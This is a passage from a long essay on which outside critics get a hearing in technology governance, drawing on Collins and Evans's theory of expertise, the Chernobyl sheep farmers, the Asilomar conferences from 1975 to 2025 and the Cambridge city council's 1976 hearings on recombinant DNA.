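# Who gets heard about a new technology: outside critics in bioethics, recombinant DNA, nanotechnology, geoengineering and AI

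## What it means for a critic to have standing

A critic has standing when those who run or regulate a technology treat the critic's objection as something they must hear and answer. Decisions about a new technology usually start with the people who build it, who are the first to know what it can do. Others, such as patients, neighbours, philosophers, campaigners, indigenous councils and city councillors, then want a say. Institutions have granted standing in very different ways. Scholars in science and technology studies, who examine how people make and use scientific knowledge, have argued for decades about how far standing should extend. The public may reject a decision made only by experts, but letting everyone decide may lead to a bad decision or none.

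One such clash took place in 2000 between Barry Barish and Harry Collins. Barish, a physicist, directed LIGO, an American project to detect gravitational waves (faint ripples in space) with laser instruments four kilometres long. Collins, a British sociologist, had been observing the physicists since the mid-1990s. He told Barish that LIGO did not yet understand the noise in its instruments well enough to build the big machines with confidence, an argument he had taken from Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already brought the noise down to the level LIGO needed, and that the extra length of the full-size machine would provide the remaining sensitivity. This was a strong reply, but Collins asked whether the prototype had run with power recycling, which LIGO would need to get more light into the instrument. It had not, so Collins asked whether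 power recycling could add noise of its own. "Of course," said Barish, but he called this technical noise, which was boring and hard work but not fundamental. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) prints the exchange.

Barish conceded the point but did not change his conclusion. Collins had been heard and properly answered, but he had no power to delay LIGO.

In that argument Barish was the practitioner, meaning someone who builds a technology or does the research that produces it. A non-practitioner critic objects to a technology, or to the way others govern it, without having done either. Such a critic can have three degrees of standing: access, which means getting in to speak; an answer, which means a reasoned reply from somebody responsible; and power, which means being able to change or stop the decision. Legal standing, the right to bring a lawsuit, is narrower. Critics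 don't always gain the three degrees in order. A judge can halt a project for a plaintiff who has never had an explanation from a scientist. Access also may not lead to an answer, since an agency can hear a thousand statements at a public hearing and reply to none of them.

### Four grounds for a hearing

Practitioners accept relevant knowledge more readily than any other ground for a critic's standing. Scientists examining parapsychology, or Jacques Benveniste's claim that water keeps a memory of substances no longer in it, called in stage magicians because they know how people cheat. The magicians had no scientific qualifications, but their work was so admired that one of them received a MacArthur "genius" award, as Collins and Evans recount in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002).

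Critics can also claim standing because a decision affects them, which requires no technical knowledge. Someone who lives beside a proposed quarry has standing because they live there. But affected people rarely all agree. A new quarry tends to lower nearby house prices and raise wages and employment, so homeowners may oppose it while people who live on a weekly wage support it.

Citizenship is a still broader basis for standing, since everyone has it. United States law recognises it to a limited extent. Federal agencies must at least give notice of proposed rules and invite comment, as Evans and Plows note in *Discriminating Citizens*, citing the Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff. This requirement gives citizens access to the process but does not change who holds power.

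Doctors, clergy, lawyers and philosophers often claim a hearing on the basis of moral or professional authority. In a British poll of March 2001, 89% of respondents said they would generally trust doctors to tell the truth and 78% said so of judges and the clergy, compared with 65% for scientists. But trusting a bishop to be honest is different from letting him settle an ethical question. The theorist Stephen Turner, whose classification of experts Collins and Evans borrow, uses theology as his example of expertise that only a group of adherents accepts. Anyone who claims standing on moral authority therefore has to expect that some listeners won't accept it.

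### The problem of extension

Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans wrote their 2002 article to work out how much weight knowledge should carry as a ground for standing, and who has it. By their own count, other authors had cited their work on expertise well over 2,300 times by 2015.

Collins and Evans begin with a sketch of how social scientists have seen science, which they admit is a caricature. In the 1950s and 1960s, most took its authority for granted and assumed that a good scientific training entitled a person to speak decisively on his own field and often on others. From the early 1970s, sociologists, Collins prominent among them, showed that experiments and theories do not settle scientific disputes by themselves and that social factors also play a part. After that, it was much harder to defend top-down decisions by a few credentialed people. Collins and Evans call this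 the problem of legitimacy. They think their colleagues have solved it, at least in theory, by showing that more people than the certified experts have something to contribute.

Widening participation in technical decisions raised the question of how far it should go, which is the problem of extension. If scientific knowledge is much like other knowledge, there is no obvious reason to exclude anyone. Collins and Evans conceded that legitimacy was still the more pressing problem in practical politics, where formally qualified experts too often made pronouncements in secret. They wanted a justification for widening participation that also set a limit on it.

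The problem is hard because politics moves faster than scientific consensus. A historian can see later who turned out to be the expert, but a minister deciding whether people should eat British beef has to choose advisers while the scientists are still arguing.

Collins and Evans propose treating expertise as something real that people acquire through experience, and they distinguish two kinds. Contributory expertise is the skill needed to do the work of a technical field. Interactional expertise is enough command of the field's language and reasoning to discuss it competently with practitioners, without being able to do the work. Collins modelled interactional expertise on himself. After nearly a decade among gravitational-wave physicists, he passed as one in an "imitation game", a test in which judges read written answers and try to tell the specialist from the pretender. The organisers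 had banned mathematical questions and edited out giveaways of style, which limits what the result shows.

This is a high bar for a critic. In Evans and Plows's scheme, critics cannot meet it by reading, even if they read the primary literature, because specialists share so much of what they know in conversation. Collins warns that a clear account of a science, such as a good popular book, leaves its readers feeling that they understand the science when they do not.

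The bar also does not depend on diplomas. Anyone with the relevant experience belongs inside the circle, and even a distinguished scientist without it belongs outside with the rest of the public. For example, a Nobel laureate in physics who comments on crop genetics is speaking as a citizen.

Collins and Evans keep the two sorts of claim apart by dividing a decision into a technical part and a political part. In the technical part, people earn their place by merit and must take part in person, because nobody can exercise a skill by proxy. In the political part, people hold rights as citizens or stakeholders, so a vote or a survey can represent them and a solicitor can act for them. Caudill (2020), in *Expertise in Political Contexts*, says one motive for the division is to make it harder to bring a political agenda into a controversy under the name of science.

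How much weight each part should get depends on the state of the science. Where specialists agree, the technical part can get most of the weight. Where they disagree but will probably settle the matter in time, as with the link between mad cow disease and its human counterpart, the political part has to count for more in the meantime. Collins and Evans expect no consensus in the foreseeable future on questions about a single unrepeatable course of events, such as the future of the climate, so the political part keeps its weight there.

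### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout reached the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The authorities imposed restrictions that badly hurt sheep farming there. Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, interviewed the farmers, and his study became the best-known case in the literature on outsiders and science.

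The farmers knew how sheep behave on the fells and where the rainwater goes, both of which mattered for limiting the contamination. They also had decades of experience with sheep grazing on mildly radioactive grass, because they worked near Windscale-Sellafield, a nuclear plant dating from soon after the Second World War. Collins and Evans judge that the farmers knew more in some respects than the Ministry of Agriculture's scientists. But the farmers had barely any access and no power. The scientists were reluctant to take their advice, and it is unclear whether any of it ever entered the official discussion.

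Other authors had read the case as proof that ordinary people possess expertise. Collins and Evans disagree. They reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms and describe two small groups of specialists, one of which happened to lack certificates. The farmers had contributory expertise and could not talk like ministry scientists. That need not have mattered. Two bodies of knowledge can combine if only one side learns the other's language, and the scientists could have learned the farmers'. Since they did not, the farmers needed a go-between who could put their points in terms the ministry would recognise: a Greenpeace scientist, say, or Wynne himself. (AIDS activists in San Francisco later got past the same obstacle by learning the language of the researchers.)

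Collins and Evans use a thought experiment to separate what the farmers knew from what they owned. In it, a group of London financiers buys the farms as a weekend retreat just before the explosion and keeps the farmers on as managers. The financiers now own the sheep and have the rights that go with owning them, but the farmers still have the knowledge. The financiers would therefore deserve a voice in the political part of the decision but not the technical part, while the farmers would still belong among the experts. The case is so easy to misread because the real farmers had a claim on both grounds.

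### Who decides what the question is

Jasanoff and Wynne replied in 2003 in the journal that had published the article, Jasanoff in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* and Wynne in *Seasick on the Third Wave?*. Both object that the scheme depends on somebody deciding which questions count as technical, and that this decision is itself political.

In his subtitle, Wynne names his target as "propositionalism", which means treating a public dispute as a disagreement over statements of fact. Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, restated the point and complained that Collins and Evans had missed it. He argues that people who resist official science object to officials deciding, on everyone's behalf, that risk is the subject. They are seldom asking to join the debate on "what are the risks?" His quarrel with Collins and Evans was about this, not about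 how much farmers know. He adds that officials who have made risk the subject can explain dissent only as ignorance of the risk science, so the old view that the public simply lacks information keeps returning.

The case of the fell farmers supports him. The authorities attributed the contamination to Chernobyl, but many farmers believed that Sellafield was at least partly to blame. One farmer told Wynne that he found it hard to know what to think: his brother worked at the plant and also helped on the farm, the valley's economy depended on Sellafield, and his farming friends from further away were sure it was to blame. Others agreed with them but kept quiet to avoid upsetting their neighbours. An inquiry into how best to manage contaminated sheep could have used all of the farmers' expertise without addressing any of this.

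Sociologists use Thomas Gieryn's idea of boundary work to describe arguments over who and what belongs inside a science, and so who may speak for it. Hudson's *Boundary work* explains that scholars first used the idea to describe how scientists defend their authority against fraud and pseudo-science, and then applied it to the line between scientific and political tasks in regulatory agencies. A ministry scientist who says that a farmer is no expert is doing boundary work, and so is a laboratory researcher who says that a philosopher is unqualified to speak on AI risk. Boundary work is attractive because it lets people dismiss an objection without refuting it. On Wynne's and Jasanoff's view, Collins and Evans are also doing boundary work when they sort a controversy into technical and political parts.

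Jasanoff has kept to this position. In *No Funeral Bells*, she and Simmet argue that facts officials design to persuade the public carry values in several ways, beginning with the choice of which facts matter. In the Harvard Magazine interview *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist*, she lists seven questions for striking a balance between an experts-only process and an open referendum, starting with who posed the questions for the experts. She also says that the verdict of a tightly knit scientific community may be enough for something as esoteric as a new subatomic particle, and Collins and Evans would agree.

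Collins and Evans answered their critics in the same issue, in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys* (2003), and the elements of a defence appear throughout the 2002 article and their later work. They accept that politics gets into science. In nineteenth-century Edinburgh, researchers on the brain saw features that matched their own positions in city politics, but nobody concludes that they should have consulted the city's politicians about the anatomy of the brain. Collins and Evans also accept that experts may be given the wrong question. On genetically modified crops, they write that scientists may not have been asked questions that reflect the public's worries, which is one reason the decision cannot be left to scientists. They argue that the distinction between technical and political can hold even when it is blurred. In a planning dispute over a quarry, the two are hopelessly tangled in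 practice, but it is still useful to ask which kind each argument is.

The hostility to their article surprised Collins and Evans. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies: Developments and Politics*, Collins (2011) recalls that they had meant it as a small addition to the field. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2017) go further in *STS as science or politics?*, where they charge that their colleagues' campaign to democratise science invites the same scepticism about experts that had come to dominate American politics.

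Collins and Evans have the stronger argument on narrow questions of fact, such as how a contaminant gets from soil into grass. Experience should count on such questions and votes should not, and excluding the farmers was clearly a mistake. Wynne and Jasanoff have the stronger argument about the earlier stage, when someone decides what to ask the experts. The separation that Collins and Evans want depends on the quality of the body that sets the question, and they say little in their article about what such a body would look like. Evans and Plows later partly filled this gap by recommending citizen juries, small panels of ordinary people who hear the experts and then deliberate.

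### The case for limiting outsiders' say

Practitioners who want fewer outsiders involved have serious arguments. The most basic is that outsiders predictably err toward too much certainty, and are likely to be surer than specialists while knowing less. Researchers directly involved in a dispute hear every counter-argument and are slow to become certain. People further away, including scientists in other fields, learn about it from summaries that leave out the doubts. Collins calls this effect "distance lends enchantment".

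Two public crashes in 1984 show that people can watch a test and still be unable to tell what it means. In July, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board ran a train at high speed into a flask of the kind used to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told television viewers that if this did not convince them, nothing would. Other experts pointed out that the engineers had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels or rails could have made the collision more dangerous. In December, NASA and the US aviation authority crashed a remotely controlled Boeing 720 to test a kerosene designed to prevent fires. The aircraft burned, and the newspapers declared the fuel a failure. Specialists saw that a steel pylon had entered one engine, that the fire was much milder than it looked and that some passengers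 could have got out.

Mistakes of this kind do damage when outsiders have power. US government advisers found that AD-X2, a battery additive launched in the mid-1940s, had no significant effect. Its supporters lobbied so hard that the director of the National Bureau of Standards lost his job. Protests from scientists got him reinstated, but the additive stayed on sale until the mid-1960s. Greenpeace blocked the disposal of the Brent Spar oil platform and later admitted that its scientific assessment had been wrong. Collins and Evans add the citizens' campaign for Laetrile, a supposed cancer cure, and the fall in British measles vaccination after rumours that the MMR vaccine caused autism.

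The next worry is delay. Nobody can prove that a technology is perfectly safe, so a critic who demands such proof can hold up any technology and harm the people who would have benefited from it. An essay on the site AIDSTruth gives the example of South Africa under President Thabo Mbeki, which denied antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women with HIV. Some commentators defended the policy by arguing that no one could prove beyond doubt that the drugs were safe and effective.

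Another problem is capture, where a small organised group speaks in the public's name. In 2003 the British government sponsored *GM Nation?*, a national debate on genetically modified crops. The vast majority of its some 670 public meetings drew people who had chosen to come, most of whom were already engaged in the argument. The organisers had foreseen this, so they also recruited 77 people to match set demographic criteria and held ten separate discussion groups with them. The recruits' views differed from the volunteers'. Evans and Plows point out that the difference matters a great deal if the meetings were supposed to show what the country thought, and much less if they were a forum for people with something informed to say. The organisers had not made clear which they wanted, so a practitioner given the results could fairly ask whom he was being told to listen to.

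These cases show that outsiders can be wrong and can do harm, but not that they are wrong more often than practitioners, because Collins and Evans chose the examples as warnings and did not count how often each group was wrong. Some of the examples also weaken the case against outsiders. The MMR scare grew out of a paper by a hospital doctor in a leading medical journal. The electricity board itself invited the public to watch the train crash because it expected a favourable verdict, and the environmental lobby would have gained from leaving the matter to specialists.

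### The four technologies

Medicine was the first of these fields to draw in outsiders. In the 1960s and 1970s, new treatments such as kidney dialysis, and scandals over experiments on people who had not consented, led philosophers, theologians and lawyers to take up questions that had been left to doctors. The field of bioethics grew out of their work.

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, which biologists first did in the early 1970s. In 1974 some of them called for a pause in the riskier experiments, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss how to resume.

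Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. In Bennett and Sarewitz's account, its origin story begins with a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman. Large government programmes began in about 2000, and public argument about the risks followed within a few years.

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the stratosphere. It was a fringe idea until 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen argued that scientists should study it, and most of the research since then has been computer modelling. It would affect people everywhere, and scientists cannot test it at full scale in a laboratory.

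## Who was invited and what could be discussed: the Asilomar conference of 1975

About 150 people attended the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA in February 1975. Scientists who want to regulate their own field still cite the meeting as a model. Its critics object mainly to the decisions the organisers made beforehand about who could come and which dangers the meeting would consider.

### From a telephone call to a moratorium

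In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and nobody knew whether it could cause cancer in people. Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, on Long Island. Robert Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist there, phoned Berg on 28 June to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and that autumn postponed the part of the experiment that worried them. Pollack had no authority over Berg, but he was a fellow specialist, and his call led Berg to reconsider.

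Broader objections had also come up that year at a summer school in Sicily, where about eighty people argued about Berg's plans over beer until midnight. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, retells the episode from a 1978 history by John Lear. The young Europeans there wanted to talk about human engineering and the control of behaviour. Berg wanted to talk about health hazards instead, but he couldn't get a chance to speak.

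The most detailed account of what followed is Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He is not a neutral witness, because he became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, in 1975 and had to turn the scientists' proposals into lasting rules.

In June 1973, at a specialist meeting in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that let researchers splice DNA from different organisms. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the participants still there on the last morning voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Soll, asked the Academy for "a study committee of appropriate individuals". Academy officials asked Singer who should lead it, and she suggested Paul Berg, who chose six colleagues, all scientists.

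In a letter published in July 1974, Berg's committee called on scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to the DNA of other viruses or to plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. The moratorium had no legal force. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, pledged to stop experiments he had already begun and sent colleagues hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits.

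The committee also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting of the scientists involved in the work, to be held early in 1975. The organizers used involvement in the work as the rule for invitations.

### The guest list

Berg took suggestions but decided the guest list himself. About 90 of the participants were American and about 60 came from twelve other countries. No organisation had a delegate. There were four lawyers. Sixteen journalists could attend if they agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, a virologist on the organising committee, told the opening session that people were there because of their expertise or their involvement in the science.

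The organisers did not apply that test consistently. Niels Jerne, a Danish immunologist, hesitated to join their committee because he did not feel competent in the field. According to Cobb, Berg replied that first-hand knowledge of the technology was not required, and that the committee needed wisdom and good judgment. A philosopher or a trade unionist could have met that description. Matthew Meselson of Harvard was absent, although he had isolated the first restriction enzyme, the type of tool that made the technique possible. He had also helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons. Cobb found no sign in Berg's or Meselson's papers that anyone had thought of inviting him.

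The scientists who did attend had gaps in their knowledge. On the second day Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection in Britain, asked the members of one expert panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had too little experience. Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute later regretted that no ecologists with a global outlook had attended.

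The most direct challenge to the guest list came from Science for the People, a grass-roots group that campaigned on the politics of science. On the third morning, participants received its members' *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*. Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues wrote that molecular biologists could not regulate recombinant DNA work wisely on their own. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had ways to take part in the decision.

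These critics were practitioners asking for other people to be heard. Jonathan Beckwith's team had been the first to isolate a gene, in 1969, and his co-signers were also bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists. Despite their expertise, the conference never formally discussed their letter. Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge biologist on the organising committee, said a year later that most people had read it and thrown it away. Nobody from the group attended. One member, Jonathan King, said it would have been "a set-up" to have a single left-winger among 150 people. He had a point, but staying away also meant that nobody in the room had a reason to insist on discussing the letter.

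A year later, Science for the People's *Gene Implantation* (1976) named the groups that the organisers should have consulted: specialists in epidemiology, occupational health and microbial ecology, the laboratory workers who ran the greatest risk, and the general public. It complained that the experimenters had instead acted as "prosecutor, judge, and jury". The complaint about epidemiology was overstated, since Anderson was there, but the one about laboratory workers was fair. The participant list identifies nobody as a technician, although by the group's count the US Army's laboratories at Fort Detrick alone had recorded 423 infections and three deaths in 25 years. The group also wrongly warned that gut bacteria with a working insulin gene would swiftly kill people. The gut breaks insulin down, which is why people with diabetes inject it.

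### What the meeting could discuss

Baltimore limited the discussion in his opening remarks. He said recombinant DNA might be the most potent technology for biological warfare. He took the matter very seriously, he said, but the meeting was not designed to deal with it.

The conference's plasmid working group, which included Richard Novick, a campaigner against biological weapons, wrote that military use was perhaps the greatest danger and that a treaty should forbid it. The organisers left this out of their draft statement. When participants asked why, Baltimore answered that the meeting was split over whether this was a practical question or a philosophical one about freedom of inquiry. Berg proposed a vaguer statement that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available, and only a few people voted against it.

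A stronger sentence would probably have changed little. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month later, and in 1980 its members agreed that it covered recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union had started a programme to develop such weapons before Asilomar, and the treaty did not stop it. But the episode shows how much control the organisers had, since even a panel of experts they had invited could not get a subject onto the agenda against the organisers' wishes.

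Human genetic engineering was also off the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch, says that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". *CRISPR Democracy* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, 2015), an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, points out that participants did not discuss patents or industrial production either. Yet the participant list included employees of Merck, General Electric and G.D. Searle, as well as Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen, who later received the first biotechnology patent.

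With these subjects off the agenda, the scientists could concentrate on laboratory safety. Brenner promoted biological containment, which meant using microbes too weak to survive if they escaped. One group of specialists stayed up that night and by morning had sketched a safer virus for carrying genes. The scientists might not have got that far in three and a half days if they had also had to debate weapons and patents.

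The lawyers, the only non-scientists with speaking roles, had their main session on the third evening. Daniel Singer, a lawyer married to Maxine Singer, had chosen the panel. He told the scientists that the public paid for their research and would have to have a say in it. Alexander Capron, a law professor, recalls in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that his job was to warn them how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped. Roger Dworkin, another law professor, described negligence and strict liability, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over their experiments. Fredrickson reports that this alarmed the scientists and made them more determined to settle the matter themselves.

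The organisers spent that night drafting a statement and handed it out in the morning, with a deadline of noon. Berg would have preferred to reach agreement without a vote, but Brenner pressed for one on whether to end the pause and resume work with safeguards. An overwhelming majority agreed. When Berg called the final vote, Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. Four or five people voted against the statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for the moratorium. The NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

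### Public policy made in private

Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts objected that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." He was right about the policy, since a federal agency adopted their text within a day, but only partly right about the privacy. Reporters from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and *Rolling Stone* attended and taped the sessions, but the embargo kept the public from learning about the decisions until the scientists had made them.

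Some of the scientists wanted to keep the decision away from government. In 1974 Baltimore described the coming meeting as a way of "avoiding governmental responses" (quoted by GMWatch). According to *Trust in Science*, Berg wrote in 2008 that researchers had feared a public debate would lead to "crippling restrictions". *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports that he also argued that the meeting succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that technical experts could address.

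The defenders can fairly claim that the scientists acted quickly and made some sacrifices. Berg's committee first met in April 1974, and federally supported laboratories had interim rules ten months later. The moratorium held back some of the most competitive researchers in biology just as their field was opening up. The rules that replaced it pushed some experiments into high-containment laboratories, which were scarce, and stayed largely intact until the end of 1978. These rules were not very permissive, even though, as Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha object, the people who wrote the recommendations had the most to gain from permissive ones. By 1977 specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ, so in this respect the scientists had been more cautious than they needed to be.

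The speed was less of an advantage than it looks. Fredrickson himself described "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" afterward, with town meetings, draft laws and attempts to win court injunctions.

Defenders also point out that none of the accidents the scientists feared is known to have happened. Fredrickson refuses to use this argument because he thinks a fair judge should consider only what people could have known in 1975. He is right to leave it out, because we cannot tell from the safety record whether the rules prevented accidents or the experiments were harmless all along. The record is also irrelevant to whether other people should have had a say.

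Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha argue that scientists narrowed the question to the risks they knew best, and that the long fight over genetically modified crops reopened everything Asilomar had excluded. The narrowing is well documented. The scientists left out the deliberate release of modified organisms because they felt unable to assess the risks reliably. It is harder to show that the narrowing caused the later fight. Companies brought the crops to market about twenty years later, and other people had made important decisions in between. The Reagan administration, for example, chose to regulate the products of genetic engineering under existing laws. A broader meeting in 1975 might have raised the questions about farmers and patents earlier without settling them.

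Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, thinks that self-regulation of this kind can win public acquiescence for a while but has bred distrust in the long run. After Asilomar, the acquiescence lasted less than a year and a half, since the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was holding hearings on recombinant DNA by the summer of 1976. The long-run claim is plausible but hard to test, because people have had many other reasons to distrust biotechnology companies since then.

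Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that scientists learned from Asilomar to treat physical risk as the main issue and themselves as the proper judges of it. In her view, this left them unprepared when countries in the Global South objected to patents on crops. The Ford School of Public Policy's summary of her argument, *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), describes the participants as American and British, but the participant list also includes French, Japanese, Soviet and Israeli scientists, among others. This error does little to weaken her argument, because the list includes nobody from an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

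### Later meetings on the same model

In 2000 Capron organised a meeting at Asilomar to ask whether the model of the 1975 conference still worked. He invited philosophers, historians and officials as well as people who had attended the first conference. Blue and Hogan recount that the participants concluded the model no longer worked, because opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised and too many scientists now had commercial interests. Other organisers have used the model since, usually inviting a broader range of people.

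In March 2010 the Climate Response Fund, a private body, held a conference at Asilomar to draw up voluntary guidelines for geoengineering research. MacCracken (2009) addressed an early notice, *Asilomar Conference on Climate Intervention Technologies*, to people already in the field, but the mix of participants was much wider than in 1975. UCAR's *Getting serious about geoengineering* reports that there were 175 specialists, with roughly equal numbers from the physical sciences, the social sciences, ethics, law and several other fields.

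Before the 2010 Asilomar geoengineering conference began, civil society groups objected in an open letter, ETC Group's *SIGN ON! Open Letter Opposing Asilomar Geoengineering Conference*, that a privately organised meeting to write rules for tests was a move down "the wrong road too soon". Like the dissenters Wynne describes, they were objecting to the question itself. Other critics suspected a conflict of interest, and in response the Fund's directors promised on the opening day never to pay for field experiments, as KQED's *Concerns Abound as Geoengineering Conference Opens* (2010) reports.

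The organising committee took comments on a draft, issued the final statement in its own name and invited participants to sign. In the statement, the committee called research "indispensable" and wanted governments and the public to decide together which schemes were acceptable, according to Physics Today's *Asilomar meeting asks, what rules for geoengineering?* (2010). The organisers endorsed the research before offering the public a say over which schemes to use.

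The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, used the same model for a conference on AI in January 2017. The organisers' list of attendees, in Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, has about 160 names, although Blue and Hogan put the attendance at over 1,000. The list includes Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who was also a sponsor. Besides the heads of large laboratories, the programme included philosophers, economists and a few people from campaigning organisations, including Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, who both spoke on a panel about policy.

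The 2017 Asilomar meeting on AI had a far broader agenda than the 1975 conference, including jobs, law and weapons. Staff at the Future of Life Institute compiled a list of principles from published reports, surveyed the attendees, revised the list, had small groups discuss it at the meeting and then polled everyone. They kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). This was more careful than the show of hands in 1975, but a 90% threshold favours statements that few people object to, and the institute still polled only the people it had invited. Even some supporters disliked the emphasis. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with a principle against assuming any upper limit on AI's abilities, but worried that it would distract people from nearer problems such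 as job losses.

Blue and Hogan think that the process restricted public engagement and strengthened industry's control over AI governance. They are right that it restricted engagement, since the public had no part in drafting the principles. Their evidence that it strengthened industry's control is weaker. The principles were voluntary, and no agency turned them into rules the next day, as the NIH had done with the 1975 recommendations. In March 2023 the institute cited the principles in an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months. In 1975 the pause came before the meeting, which decided how to end it.

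The fiftieth-anniversary meeting, in February 2025, was partly an attempt to answer the critics of the first. Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, and Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, gathered 300 people from six continents, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Artists and members of civil society groups attended as well as scientists, and fifty places went to "Next Generation Leaders". One of these was Kosmehl (2025), who works for the campaign group Save Our Seeds and wanted to see how today's scientists took responsibility for the risks of their work. The programme included biological weapons, which Baltimore had excluded from discussion in 1975, and the release of modified organisms outside the laboratory.

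The wider group that met in 2025 had less to decide than the participants in 1975, who had to say whether suspended experiments could restart. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* describes the later event as "dialogue and debate". Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public (2025) that the original meeting would be hard to repeat. In 1975 so few people did this work that they could more or less control it by agreeing among themselves. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he no longer thinks that researchers alone should decide how to use them.

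## Appeals to city councils and courts over recombinant DNA

The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference chose who attended, but they had no say over building permits in Cambridge, Massachusetts. When Harvard decided to build a laboratory there for recombinant DNA work, biologists who had failed to persuade the university took their case to the city council. Other critics went to federal court. Councillors and judges knew little about genetics, but they already had the legal power to stop a project.

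### How the dispute reached City Hall

The rules the NIH drafted after Asilomar ranked laboratories from P1, with the fewest physical barriers, to P4, with airlocks and showers. Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory, which has controlled access and keeps its air from flowing out when someone opens the door. In February 1976 the university advertised a public meeting in the classified section of a local paper, but few people came. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of local regulation around Boston, notes that the advertisement described a plan to "renovate" space and did not mention recombinant DNA.

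Several Harvard biologists objected. Carroll Williams said he would move his offices if the university built the laboratory. Ruth Hubbard feared that researchers would create a disease-causing form of *E. coli* and carry it out of the building. Walter Gilbert, who planned to work there, told The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, that this was about as likely as a meteorite devastating Cambridge the next day. A university committee approved the experiments on 4 June.

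By then worried scientists had invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch the committee at work. On 8 June a weekly paper, the *Boston Phoenix*, ran a cover story titled "Biohazards at Harvard", and a secretary to Mayor Alfred Vellucci noticed it. Vellucci's supporters lived in industrial East Cambridge, and he had been picking fights with Harvard for years, once proposing to pave over Harvard Yard for parking. Within a week the council had ordered a hearing, and the mayor's assistant said Harvard had to show that the research was safe.

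The council held two hearings in front of overflowing crowds, on 23 June and 7 July. Vellucci talked about Frankenstein, but he also asked what would go into the sewers, and why a P3 laboratory should be put in one of the most densely populated cities in the country when a P4 laboratory somewhere remote might be safer. He asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if this were happening in Brookline, where the dean lived, and the dean admitted he would sympathise with the mayor.

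These questions mattered legally because Massachusetts towns had long had the power to remove or prevent "causes of sickness". A council that could not rule on the wisdom of genetic engineering could still ban it as a danger to health. Scheffler sees Vellucci's lasting contribution as making recombinant DNA a matter for the people who lived near the laboratories. Scientists had discussed it as a danger to laboratory workers or to humanity in general.

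Science for the People complained in *Current Opinion* (1976) that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides. The group also reported that the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. Scheffler describes a moratorium on all recombinant DNA work, but the 1976 account is more convincing because the group was complaining that the lower-risk experiments could continue. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

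### A board of residents

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In his letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had rejected two suggestions about the board's membership. Some people wanted a panel of scientists, but the dispute was among scientists, and he doubted he could find any who knew the subject and had not already taken a side. Others wanted supporters and opponents of the research to sit with a few neutral citizens, but he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members.

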